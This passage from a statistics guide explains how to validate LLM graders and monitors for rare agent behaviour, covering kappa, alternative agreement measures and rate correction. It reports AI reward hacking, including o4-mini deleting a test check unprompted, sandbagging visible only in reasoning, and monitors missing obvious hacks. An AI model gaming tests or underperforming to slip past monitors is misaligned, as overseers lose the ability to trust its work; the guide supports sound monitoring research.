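The nearest medical equivalent to a control set is a study that separately recruits people with a confirmed disease and people without it. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that such studies tend to include unrealistically clear-cut cases. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues explain in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016) that researchers generally recommend the design only for the first evaluation of a test. They had to use it themselves to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school, because the condition they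 were testing for was so rare. Developers of graders face the same constraint, so they have good reason to use controls first and then look for natural positives.

### Prompted and natural cases in MALT and RH-Detect

MALT contains both natural and prompted positives. Of its 10,919 transcripts, 103 show unprompted reward hacking, and 1,505 come from agents prompted to behave in ways related to sandbagging. Reviewers confirmed that 1,014 transcripts are benign. Another 8,229 are presumed benign, but METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong and left all 8,229 out of its monitoring results.

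METR gave several language models the transcripts in chunks, repeating the first five messages each time for context, and asked for a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a threshold that flagged 5% of benign runs, they caught 87% of the reward hacks and 78% of the sandbagging.

The monitors METR tested did better on the natural reward hacks than on the mostly prompted sandbagging. The two groups show different behaviours, so this result does not mean that natural cases are easier to detect. A reward hack usually leaves evidence in the agent's code, while sandbagging may be visible only in its reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning, detection of sandbagging got worse but detection of reward hacking hardly changed. A fair comparison would need natural and prompted examples of the same behaviour on similar tasks.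 METR could not easily make one, since prompting models to reward hack "did not work very well" and it found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging.

The 87% may also be too high for natural reward hacks in general, because the searches that found the positives were more likely to find hacks with visible signs. During an evaluation of GPT-5, METR's monitors missed a few obvious reward hacks that its staff found by other methods. METR concludes that strong performance on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

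RH-Detect records how each of its eleven datasets was made, but Quan and colleagues do not report detection rates separately for prompted and natural cases. Their results for individual datasets suggest that natural positives are not always harder to detect. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini removed a check from a test file without being told to cheat. The four strongest detectors among those run on all six datasets in the main test classified 98% to 100% of these transcripts correctly. TRACE contains prompted reward hacks, yet the same four detectors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT together than on the other datasets.

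The untrained Qwen3.5-4B has an AUROC of 0.969 on Countdown-Code and 0.716 on TRACE. All the positives in Countdown-Code involve the same change to the same file, while TRACE covers 54 kinds of reward hack in multi-turn coding transcripts. These differences may affect a control's difficulty more than whether anyone prompted the behaviour, so a team should judge difficulty by the control's content as well as its origin.

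### Reporting controls separately

A team should report results on controls separately from results on the natural sample and never pool the two. Suppose the natural sample contains ten equally weighted positives and the grader catches six, for a measured sensitivity of 60% (Wilson interval 31% to 83%). If the team adds 20 controls and the grader catches them all, the pooled figure is 26 out of 30, or 87% (70% to 95%). The estimate is higher and looks more precise, but the team has learned nothing new about natural cases. The team could raise the figure almost to 100% by adding more easy controls.

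Weighting can't fix this, because nobody drew the controls from the population and they stand for no transcripts in it.

Different kinds of control also need separate figures. Usami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 pairs of identical answers. It called all 40 pairs of ordinary text a tie, but preferred one answer in all 80 pairs that were empty or contained only spaces. Reporting only the pooled error rate of 67% would hide the fact that the judge made no errors on ordinary text. For a behaviour grader, the report should give the number of controls caught at each level of subtlety and depth, the false alarms on matched negatives, the method used to make the controls and the number of base transcripts behind them.

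## Why Cohen's kappa is preferred to raw agreement

After a team has labelled a natural sample and filled in the two-by-two table, readers usually want a single figure for how well the grader and the humans agree. Raw agreement is a poor choice because, in the running example, the line of code that always answers "no" scores 99.0% and the real grader only 97.8%. Cohen's kappa instead starts from how often the two raters would agree if their verdicts were unrelated.

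### The formula

Kappa is defined as

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement, also called observed agreement, with chance agreement. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each rater kept the same overall rate of "yes" but gave verdicts without regard to the transcripts. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible. It is therefore 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

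To calculate chance agreement, we need only the two marginal rates, which are the shares of transcripts to which each rater says "yes". Call the human's rate h and the grader's rate g. If the verdicts are unrelated, both raters say "yes" to a share h × g of the transcripts and both say "no" to a share (1 − h) × (1 − g). Adding the two gives

chance agreement = h × g + (1 − h) × (1 − g)

When both raters rarely say "yes", the probability that both say "no" by chance is close to 1, so they will agree on almost every item even if they label the items without reading them.

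Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, uses invented data to show that raw agreement can be high even when an observer misses every case. Observer A examines 100 subjects and says "yes" to 20. Observers B and C each agree with A on 80 subjects, but B finds ten of A's 20 cases, while C says "no" to everyone. Kappa is 0.37 for B and 0 for C. A fourth observer, D, says "yes" to 20 subjects with no relation to A's choices. D agrees with A on 68 subjects, but kappa is also 0.

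### Kappa in the running example

The humans label 1% of the 10,000 transcripts positive, and the grader flags 278, or 2.78%. Observed agreement is 0.978.

chance agreement = 0.01 × 0.0278 + 0.99 × 0.9722 = 0.963

kappa = (0.978 − 0.963) / (1 − 0.963) = 0.41

For the line of code that always answers "no", g is zero and observed agreement is 0.990.

chance agreement = 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.990

kappa = (0.990 − 0.990) / (1 − 0.990) = 0

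Of these two graders, raw agreement ranks the useless one first and kappa ranks it last.

Kappa can also be calculated from disagreements, which may be easier to follow. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreements. The real grader disagrees with the humans on 218 transcripts, whereas a grader that flagged 278 transcripts at random would disagree on about 372. The ratio is 0.59, so kappa is 0.41. The always-"no" code disagrees with the humans on only 100 transcripts, but the expected number is also 100, because any rater that flags nothing would disagree on those same transcripts. The ratio is therefore 1 and kappa is 0.

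Kappa also avoids the tuning mistake described earlier, where raw agreement favoured the stricter prompt:

| Grader | Hits | False alarms | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80 | 198 | 97.8% | 96.3% | 0.41 |
| Stricter prompt | 20 | 10 | 99.1% | 98.7% | 0.30 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 |

A team tuning for kappa would keep the original prompt.

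Negative values are less informative when the behaviour is rare. If the grader flagged 278 transcripts and all were false alarms, kappa would be −0.015, which is hard to tell apart from the zero that a grader that flags nothing would get.

### What kappa assumes

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, published in *Educational and Psychological Measurement*. A nominal scale is a set of categories with no order, such as types of diagnosis. Cohen's version was for two raters. In 1971, Joseph Fleiss published a version for larger groups, which a team might use to compare several labellers.

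Kappa treats the two raters alike, so it would stay the same if the grader and the human swapped verdicts on every transcript. This suits a comparison of two psychiatrists when neither is the authority. In a validation, however, the hand label is the reference, and kappa does not distinguish a miss from a false alarm, even though they have different consequences.

The chance term rests on a model of guessing. *Beyond kappa* (1999), a review of agreement measures, explains that this model assumes the raters' reports are statistically independent and takes their marginal rates from the data, allowing the two rates to differ. The guessing model only sets the level of agreement that kappa scores as zero, so using it doesn't require believing that a language model really guesses at a fixed rate of 2.78%. That level depends on the grader's own flag rate, so two graders tested on the same transcripts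 can have different levels of chance agreement, as the table shows.

Many graders return a rating instead of a yes or no, and plain kappa penalises a 4 against a 5 as much as a 0 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, gave partial credit for near misses. The calculation still uses the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but weights each disagreement by its size. With linear weights, a gap of three steps counts three times as much as a gap of one, and with quadratic weights nine times as much. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed the diagnoses that two neurologists gave to 149 patients in Winnipeg, on a four-step scale from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same step for 43% of patients. For these diagnoses, kappa is 0.21 without weights, 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52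 with quadratic weights. Because the choice of weights can change the result this much, a team should make it before seeing the results and name the weights in the report.

### Why no threshold certifies a grader

Landis and Koch also attached words to ranges of kappa, and researchers still use them:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
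| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis data. They did not derive the cut-offs from any study of what happens when people rely on raters at each level. Douglas Altman later published a slightly different version, which Bland prefers partly because "almost perfect" seems to him too good to be true. Bland regards both scales as only guides.

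Readers can learn little about a grader's errors from a label such as "moderate". In the running example, a kappa of 0.41 just qualifies for that label, yet seven in ten of the grader's flags are wrong and it misses one positive in five. A different grader could reach the same kappa by catching 26 of the 100 positives and raising no false alarms. The first grader is far more useful if people read every flag, since they can discard its false alarms, but the second is safer if each flag automatically suspends a user's account. A cut-off of 0.40 would pass both graders and a cut-off of 0.60 would fail both, however the team planned to use them.

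People can also fail to meet a high kappa threshold. The two careful labellers described earlier, who each recognise 90% of positives and 99% of negatives, would have a kappa of only 0.42 with each other when the base rate is 1%. A rule that required "substantial" agreement would reject both. The running example's grader scores 0.41 against perfect labels. It would score about 0.30 against one labeller's uncorrected labels if the grader's errors were unrelated to the labeller's.

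A team also cannot set its target from other studies' results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected ten studies comparing language-model judges with human experts, and their kappas ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. Kappa depends on the base rate as well as on the raters. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that kappas from different studies cannot be compared reliably for this sort of reason, and that a level of agreement sufficient in one setting may not be in another.

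A better starting point is the decision that depends on the grader. A team estimating how often a behaviour occurs can ask how far the grader's errors would shift the estimate. A team trying to catch incidents can decide how many misses it can tolerate. Both teams need the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and can then use kappa to check that the grader agrees with the hand labels more often than it would by flagging at random at the same rate.

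### An interval for kappa

Bland gives a simple formula for the standard error of kappa:

standard error = √(observed × (1 − observed) / n) / (1 − chance)

The 95% interval is kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If people had labelled all 10,000 transcripts in the running example, and those transcripts were a sample from a larger population, the interval would run from 0.34 to 0.49. For a uniform sample of 200 transcripts with the same proportions, it would run from −0.13 to 0.96.

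The interval is wide because kappa divides by 1 − chance agreement. When chance agreement is 0.963, the divisor is 0.037, so an error of one percentage point in raw agreement becomes an error of about 0.27 in kappa. The formula is also unreliable here. Bland advises using it only when there are more than about five agreements and more than about five disagreements, and a sample of 200 would contain about four disagreements. The formula also treats chance agreement as known, although the team estimated the base rate from two positives.

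A bootstrap avoids that last assumption. The team resamples the labelled transcripts, keeping each one's hand label and grader verdict together, and recalculates the marginal rates, chance agreement and kappa each time.

Suppose the sample of 200 contains two positives, and the grader flags both but also raises four false alarms. Kappa is 0.49, with a bootstrap interval from 0 to roughly 0.9, which covers nearly everything from a useless grader to an excellent one. About 13% of the resamples contain no positives. Kappa is zero in most of these, but in a few the grader also flags nothing, and kappa becomes zero divided by zero. Jarmak describes the same case, in which two graders pass every item and agree perfectly but kappa is undefined. The program should count and report the undefined resamples, because some software drops them silently.

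The result also depends on individual verdicts. If the grader had missed one of the two positives, kappa would have been 0.28, and if it had missed both, about −0.01.

Estimates of kappa are much more precise when both answers are common. In Bland's example, 94 schoolchildren said whether they had ever smoked a cigarette, once in a questionnaire and once to an interviewer. About two-thirds said yes each time. Kappa is 0.80 with an interval of 0.67 to 0.93, far narrower than the interval from 200 transcripts with two positives.

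If several transcripts come from the same task, the team should resample whole tasks. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) likewise resamples 50 labelled answers by prompt, so that answers to the same prompt stay together.

For a stratified sample, the team builds the table from the weights and resamples within each stratum. With the earlier split of 100 flagged and 300 unflagged transcripts, the interval for kappa is roughly 0.3 to 0.5, much narrower than a uniform sample of 400 would give. The narrow interval can create false confidence about misses. If the unflagged sample contains no misses, estimated sensitivity is 100% and kappa is about 0.44. If it contains three, estimated sensitivity drops to 45%, but kappa drops only to about 0.34. Kappa changes so little because it depends largely on false alarms, which far outnumber misses in this example and are measured well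 by the 100 flagged labels. The team therefore needs a separate interval for sensitivity.

### An audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison so far of raw agreement and kappa for language-model judges. It covers 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. In each benchmark, the judge reads two responses and decides which is better. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers labelled with expert preferences, including ties. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response.

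On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points higher than its kappa (multiplied by 100). The average gap was smaller on JudgeBench, at about 24 points, and on RewardBench, at about 10. Three of the judges show the pattern:

| Judge | MT-Bench: raw, kappa | JudgeBench: raw, kappa | RewardBench: raw, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85%, 0.49 | 96%, 0.88 | 94%, 0.88 |
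| GPT-5.4 | 84%, 0.46 | 81%, 0.61 | 94%, 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84%, 0.47 | 66%, 0.28 | 89%, 0.77 |

Two more results give further reason not to assume that a kappa measured on one task will hold on another. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa is "moderate" on one benchmark and "almost perfect" on the other two, by Landis and Koch's labels. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

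Norman and colleagues attribute the 37-point gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels. But under their own formula, raw agreement of 85% and chance agreement of one third would give a kappa of 0.78, not the 0.48 or so that they report. The discrepancy probably arises because their raw agreement leaves out every comparison that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement really is one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies about 65% agreement on all the comparisons. In that case, roughly 20 of the 37 points come from the ties and 17 from the correction for chance. The range of 33 to 41 points is therefore a poor guide to how much the correction alone would lower another judge's score.

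They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balance lowers it when the number of labels is fixed and both raters use them at similar rates. Two raters who each say "yes" half the time agree by chance on 50% of items, and two who each say "yes" 1% of the time agree by chance on 98%. The healthcare review may contain a similar mistake. It cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the gap to one category dominating. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, close to the 50% that two evenly used categories would produce.

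The audit supports reporting kappa alongside raw agreement, but none of its three benchmarks involves a rare behaviour. On MT-Bench, the four judges with the lowest raw agreement also have the four lowest kappas, so correcting for chance agreement changes the judges' scores more than their ranking. When the behaviour occurs in only 1% of cases, the correction can reverse the ranking.

The audit's closest example of a rare behaviour is an accident of how RewardBench's data is loaded. The standard loading program always puts the better response first, so the correct answer is "A" for every item. With only one answer in the reference labels, observed and chance agreement are equal, and kappa is zero for every judge, however good. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions, the kappas rose to between 0.62 and 0.90. A team whose labelled sample happens to contain no positives has the same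 problem, but shuffling won't help. The team has to find some positives before it can use kappa to assess the grader.

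## Where kappa misleads and what to report with it

Even when a labelled sample contains positives, kappa depends on how common the behaviour is as well as how well the grader detects it.

### The same grader at different base rates

The grader in the running example flags 80% of positives and 2% of negatives. If those two rates stay fixed and only the base rate changes, kappa changes as follows:

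| Base rate | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.41 |
| 0.1% | 0.07 |

By Landis and Koch's labels, the grader's agreement drops from "substantial" to "slight" even though it gets no worse at grading transcripts. Its kappa peaks at about 0.82, when roughly a quarter of transcripts are positive, and falls back to 0.07 when 99% are positive.

Kappa falls at low base rates because false alarms swamp the hits. When almost every transcript is a correct negative, kappa is close to

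2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

In the running example, F1 is 160/378, or 0.42, and kappa is 0.41. If the base rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, nine in ten of the hits disappear but nearly all the false alarms remain.

A team that tests this grader on 100 positives and 100 negatives will therefore report a kappa of about 0.78, although its kappa in the population is 0.41. Enrichment can also lower kappa. In the earlier sample of 100 flagged and 300 unflagged transcripts, 71 of the flagged ones are false alarms on average, and the unweighted kappa is 0.37. Weighting the counts brings it back to 0.41.

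For the same reason, a higher kappa on one dataset doesn't mean a grader is better than one tested on another dataset. A grader that catches 60% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives is worse on both counts than the one in the running example, but its kappa is 0.54 at a base rate of 10%.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that report kappa for both an enriched sample and a random one. It tested whether writing a story about one's own life with an AI system changes policy attitudes, and used GPT-4.1-mini to find survey answers from people whose views had been settled beforehand. The model marked about 10% of answers. Two people then labelled 200 answers without seeing the model's labels. Of these, 100 were a random sample of all answers. The other 100 were an enriched sample of 55 answers that an earlier version of the prompt had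 flagged and 45 that it had not.

| Pair | Kappa, all 200 | Kappa, random 100 | Raw agreement, all 200 | Raw agreement, random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and rater A | 0.91 | 0.71 | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Model and rater B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Raters A and B | 0.83 | 0.80 | 92.5% | 96.0% |

The model and rater B agreed more often on the random half than on the full sample, yet their kappa was lower. The lower base rate explains only part of the drop. Across all 200 answers, the model found 58 of rater A's 63 positives and raised three false alarms. With those error rates and the random half's 9% positives, kappa would be about 0.84, but the observed kappa was 0.71.

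Some of the remaining gap may come from how the team chose the enriched half. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that selecting answers by a model's label can inflate agreement with the model. Chance may explain the rest. Each rater marked only 9 or 13 positives in the random half, and the interval for the 0.71 runs from 0.39 to 0.93. The answers were short survey responses, which are easier to label than agent transcripts.

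### Which errors the grader makes

Kappa can even be higher for a grader that misses most of the behaviour than for one that catches most of it. In the running example, a grader that catches 30 of the 100 positives and raises five false alarms has a kappa of 0.44, slightly above the 0.41 of the grader that catches 80.

A team that chose by kappa would miss 50 more real cases and read 193 fewer false alarms. If it would rather read four false alarms than miss one real case, it would do better with the grader that catches 80.

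Combining results across several behaviours can also obscure the result for a rare one. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, describe two ways to combine them. Averaging the separate kappas fails if one of them is undefined, which happens when neither rater ever marks that behaviour. Pooling avoids this problem by averaging observed agreement and chance agreement across behaviours, then calculating a single kappa.

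Rare behaviours have very little influence on pooled kappa, though. Suppose a grader checks for two behaviours, one in 50% of transcripts and the other in 1%, with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity for both. The pooled kappa is 0.75. Replacing the check for the rare behaviour with code that always returns "no" raises the pooled kappa to 0.76. Each behaviour therefore needs its own row in a validation report.

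### The kappa paradox

Raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa if one answer is much more common than the other. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in 1990 in two papers called *High agreement but low kappa*, and statisticians now call it the kappa paradox.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, use invented data on 100 subjects to show that kappa can differ between tables with the same raw agreement. In one table, two observers both say "yes" to 40 subjects and both say "no" to 45. In another, they both say "yes" to 80 and both say "no" to 5. Raw agreement is 85% in each case, but kappa is 0.70 in the balanced table and 0.32 in the unbalanced one.

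Feinstein and Cicchetti also objected that kappa can be higher when two raters say "yes" at different rates than when their rates are similar. Two other tables both have 60% raw agreement, but kappa is 0.13 when the raters say "yes" to 60 and 70 subjects, and 0.26 when they say "yes" to 60 and 30.

Kappa can be higher for a grader that flags more transcripts than the humans do, and this can be the right result. Suppose two graders each make 100 mistakes in the running example. One flags 200 transcripts, including all 100 positives, and has a kappa of 0.66. The other flags 100 transcripts, of which 50 are positives, and has a kappa of 0.49. The first grader flags twice as many transcripts as the humans do, but it misses no positives, while the second misses 50.

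Researchers often cite the paradox to explain a low kappa. In three recent examples, the published figures show that the raters hardly ever agreed on the rare answer.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for actions that went beyond their instructions. It compared three language-model judges with the majority verdict of three people on 200 runs. One question was whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing packages the task didn't need. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human verdict on 92.5% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 98%, but kappa was −0.01 for both. The paper attributes the low kappa largely to the kappa paradox, since violations were rare.

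If the agreement figures and the kappas describe the same 200 runs, neither judge caught any violation the humans marked. Claude disagreed with the humans on four runs, and catching even one violation would have raised its kappa to about 0.3. The rounded figures fit only one pattern, in which the humans marked one violation, both judges missed it, and Gemini wrongly flagged 14 other runs while Claude wrongly flagged three.

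A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the humans on 99.5% of runs, so a kappa near zero fairly summarises the judges' performance on this sample. But one positive is far too few to estimate their sensitivity. The false alarms are better measured, and they matter because the researchers used Gemini for their main results, where it flagged environment violations in up to 53% of runs, depending on the agent and task. Wrongly flagging about 7% of clean runs could explain many of the lower rates, but not the highest.

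In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how models that accept images describe politically sensitive pictures. Three experts answered the same questions about 200 responses, including whether each response was in the language of the prompt. On the language question, pairs of experts agreed 99% of the time on average, but their mean kappa was only 0.17. Yang and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the extreme base rate, since the experts marked the language as matching in 99.3% of their labels.

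That leaves four of the 600 labels marking a switch of language by the model. Given the agreement rate, these must be spread over three responses, one marked by two experts and the other two by one expert each. The experts gave the same answer 99% of the time, but they did not agree on which responses were the exceptions. Three such responses are too few to tell whether they would usually disagree.

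Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three gave the same answer for 84% of trials, but kappa was 0.04. One evaluator never answered "community". The other two gave that answer for four and six trials, and the published totals imply that both gave it for only one trial.

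### Four alternatives

Several other statistics avoid kappa's correction for chance or change it. The simplest is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993. It sets chance agreement to one half, as if both answers were equally common:

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

The adjusted kappa is raw agreement on a different scale, so the two rank graders in the same order. Byrt and colleagues also recommended reporting measures of prevalence and bias next to kappa, so readers can see what the adjustment removes.

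The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another measure, AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance agreement. If q is the average of the two raters' rates of "yes", then

AC1 = (observed agreement − 2q(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

For a yes/no label, 2q(1 − q) is at most one half. When one answer is very rare, it approaches zero, so AC1 almost equals raw agreement.

Positive agreement leaves out the correct negatives:

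positive agreement = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

At low base rates, kappa approaches the measure computer scientists call F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which lies closer to the lower of the two. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting this measure together with negative agreement, which is calculated the same way but with correct negatives in place of hits.

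The Matthews coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of verdicts, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0:

Matthews = (hits × correct negatives − misses × false alarms) / √(positives × negatives × flagged × unflagged)

When the behaviour is rare, it is close to the square root of precision times sensitivity.

The table compares these statistics on the 10,000 transcripts in the running example. The last row is for a grader whose 278 flags are all wrong.

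| Grader | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | F1 | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hits, 198 false alarms | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 30 hits, 5 false alarms | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 | undefined |
| No hits, 278 false alarms | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0 | −0.02 |

PABAK and AC1 are both higher for the always-"no" code than for the grader that catches 80 positives. AC1 is 0.96 for a grader that catches no positives at all. F1, the Matthews coefficient and kappa all separate the two graders that catch positives from the two that don't. For the always-"no" code, the Matthews formula gives zero divided by zero, which software usually prints as 0. All three metrics are also higher for the grader that catches only 30 positives than for the one that catches 80, so none of them can replace a decision about how much a missed positive matters.

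F1 and the Matthews coefficient also depend on the base rate. For the grader in the running example, F1 falls from 0.88 at a base rate of 50% to 0.07 at 0.1%, and the Matthews coefficient falls from 0.79 to 0.17. On a balanced test set, a grader that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.67.

### The dispute over prevalence

Supporters of AC1 argue that kappa is too low for good raters. Gwet traces the problem to kappa's term for chance agreement, which can come close to 1 even when the raters are not guessing. At a base rate of 1%, the two careful labellers described earlier have a kappa of only 0.42 but an AC1 of 0.98.

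Zec and colleagues conclude that it might always be appropriate to use AC1. They warn that kappa becomes unreliable once one answer accounts for more than about 60% of cases. Shankar and Bangdiwala also find that AC1 behaves better than kappa on unbalanced tables, but they recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised, partly because it stays close to raw agreement. This is a weakness when the behaviour is rare. In the running example, the B-statistic is 0.98 for the grader and 0.99 for the code that always answers "no".

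Werner Vach and Oke Gerke replied in 2023 that AC1 is not a substitute for kappa. They point out that the term Gwet subtracts, 2q(1 − q), is the expected rate at which two unrelated raters would *disagree* if both said "yes" at rate q. AC1 therefore rises as one answer becomes rarer and raw agreement stays the same, while kappa falls. Unrelated raters can also have an AC1 far from zero. In the running example, a grader that flagged 278 transcripts at random would have an AC1 of about 0.96. Vach and Gerke therefore advise against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1.

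Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence does not matter. The running example supports his view when the purpose is detection. As the base rate drops from 50% to 0.1%, the grader's flags become less useful, until 96% of them are wrong. Kappa reflects this by falling from 0.78 to 0.07, while AC1 rises from 0.78 to 0.98.

A low kappa can also point to a real problem that AC1 hides. Zec and colleagues asked evaluators to identify each trial's design, and most answers were "parallel". Kappa was 0.23, while AC1 was 0.78. They acknowledge that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs. A team that looked only at AC1 would have had little reason to train the evaluators.

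### Human consistency and grader detection

Part of the dispute comes from using the same statistics for different purposes. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that agreement between two raters is often called reliability, while agreement with a trusted reference is called validity. Comparing two human labellers therefore tests reliability, and scoring a grader against adjudicated hand labels tests validity.

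When two people label the same transcripts, raw agreement or AC1 describes how often a transcript would get a different label if the other person had read it. This is useful when every label matters equally. But if the team will use the labels to measure a grader's sensitivity, it also needs to know whether the labellers find the same positives. The two careful labellers have a high AC1 but would confirm only 43% of each other's positives.

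Sensitivity and specificity matter more than kappa for a grader, and Yang and colleagues illustrate what a single agreement figure can conceal. They also asked whether each response advanced the Chinese government's official narrative. A majority of the experts said that 41 of the 200 responses did. Claude Opus 4.7, the study's main judge, identified 18 of these and wrongly flagged three others.

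The judge's raw agreement was 87%, with a kappa of 0.51 and an AC1 of 0.82. That AC1 is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, but the judge missed 56% of the positives. Yang and colleagues report this low recall and treat their measured rates as lower bounds. The experts' raw agreement with each other on this question was only 65%, so some of the apparent misses may be matters of interpretation.

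### What to report

A validation report should start with the four counts: hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives. Readers can use them to calculate every statistic in this section and to see whether high agreement is based on 50 positives or one. If the sample is stratified, the report should give the raw counts in each stratum as well as the weighted totals.

Weighted sensitivity and specificity come next, each with an interval and the method used to calculate it. Readers whose transcripts are similar but have a different base rate can combine these figures with their own rate to estimate precision. Kappa can follow, with the base rate and a description of how the team chose the sample. If the team enriched the sample, it should report the weighted kappa and, where possible, the kappa on a purely random part of the sample, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did.

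For the sample of 400 described earlier, with one miss among the unflagged transcripts, the report might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Sample | 100 of 278 flagged and 300 of 9,722 unflagged transcripts, drawn at random |
| Labels, flagged | 29 positive, 71 negative |
| Labels, unflagged | 1 positive, 299 negative |
| Weighted counts | 81 hits, 32 misses, 197 false alarms, 9,690 correct negatives |
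| Sensitivity | 71% (bootstrap within strata, roughly 40% to 100%) |
| Specificity | 98.0% (from the Wilson interval for flagged transcripts, 97.8% to 98.3%) |
| Precision | 29% (Wilson, 21% to 39%) |
| Kappa | 0.40, weighted, at an estimated base rate of 1.1% (bootstrap, roughly 0.3 to 0.5) |

The width of the sensitivity interval is the most important thing in this table. If a report gave only the kappa of 0.40, readers could not tell that the estimate of misses is based on a single transcript.

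The report should include agreement between the human labellers in separate rows, calculated from their labels before any discussion. These rows should show how many transcripts each person marked positive and how many both did. If nobody found a positive, the report should note that sensitivity cannot be measured from the sample and omit kappa, because a zero could be mistaken for a result.

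## Correcting a measured rate and reading a result of zero

In the running example, the grader flags 2.78% of transcripts, but only 1% are positives. A team that knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the base rate from the flag rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Flags come from the positives that the grader catches and the negatives that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

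Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. In the running example it recovers the true rate:

(0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 1%

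The grader would flag 2% of transcripts even if none were positive, so the correction subtracts 2 percentage points from the flag rate, leaving 0.78%. It then divides by 0.78 because each percentage point of base rate raises the flag rate by only 0.78 points.

Lee and colleagues also show that the uncorrected flag rate is too high when the base rate is below the point where misses and false alarms cancel, and too low when it is above. For this grader, that point is 9.1%. A stricter grader can still give too low a rate for a rare behaviour. The stricter prompt described earlier, which catches 20 positives and raises 10 false alarms, flags 0.3% of transcripts when 1% are positives.

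A team with a stratified sample of the same transcripts doesn't need the formula, because adding up the weights already gives the base rate. The correction is useful for a new batch that nobody has labelled, such as next month's transcripts. It assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new batch as in the validation.

### How specificity dominates the error

At low base rates, a small mistake in specificity changes the answer completely:

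| Assumed specificity | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|
| 97.0% | −0.29% |
| 97.5% | 0.36% |
| 98.0% | 1.0% |
| 98.5% | 1.6% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. Assuming 70% or 90% instead of 80% gives 1.1% or 0.9%.

An interval for the corrected rate therefore has to include the uncertainty in both error rates. Lee and colleagues add up three sources of variance:

variance = [flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / graded + (1 − base rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / negatives + base rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / positives] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

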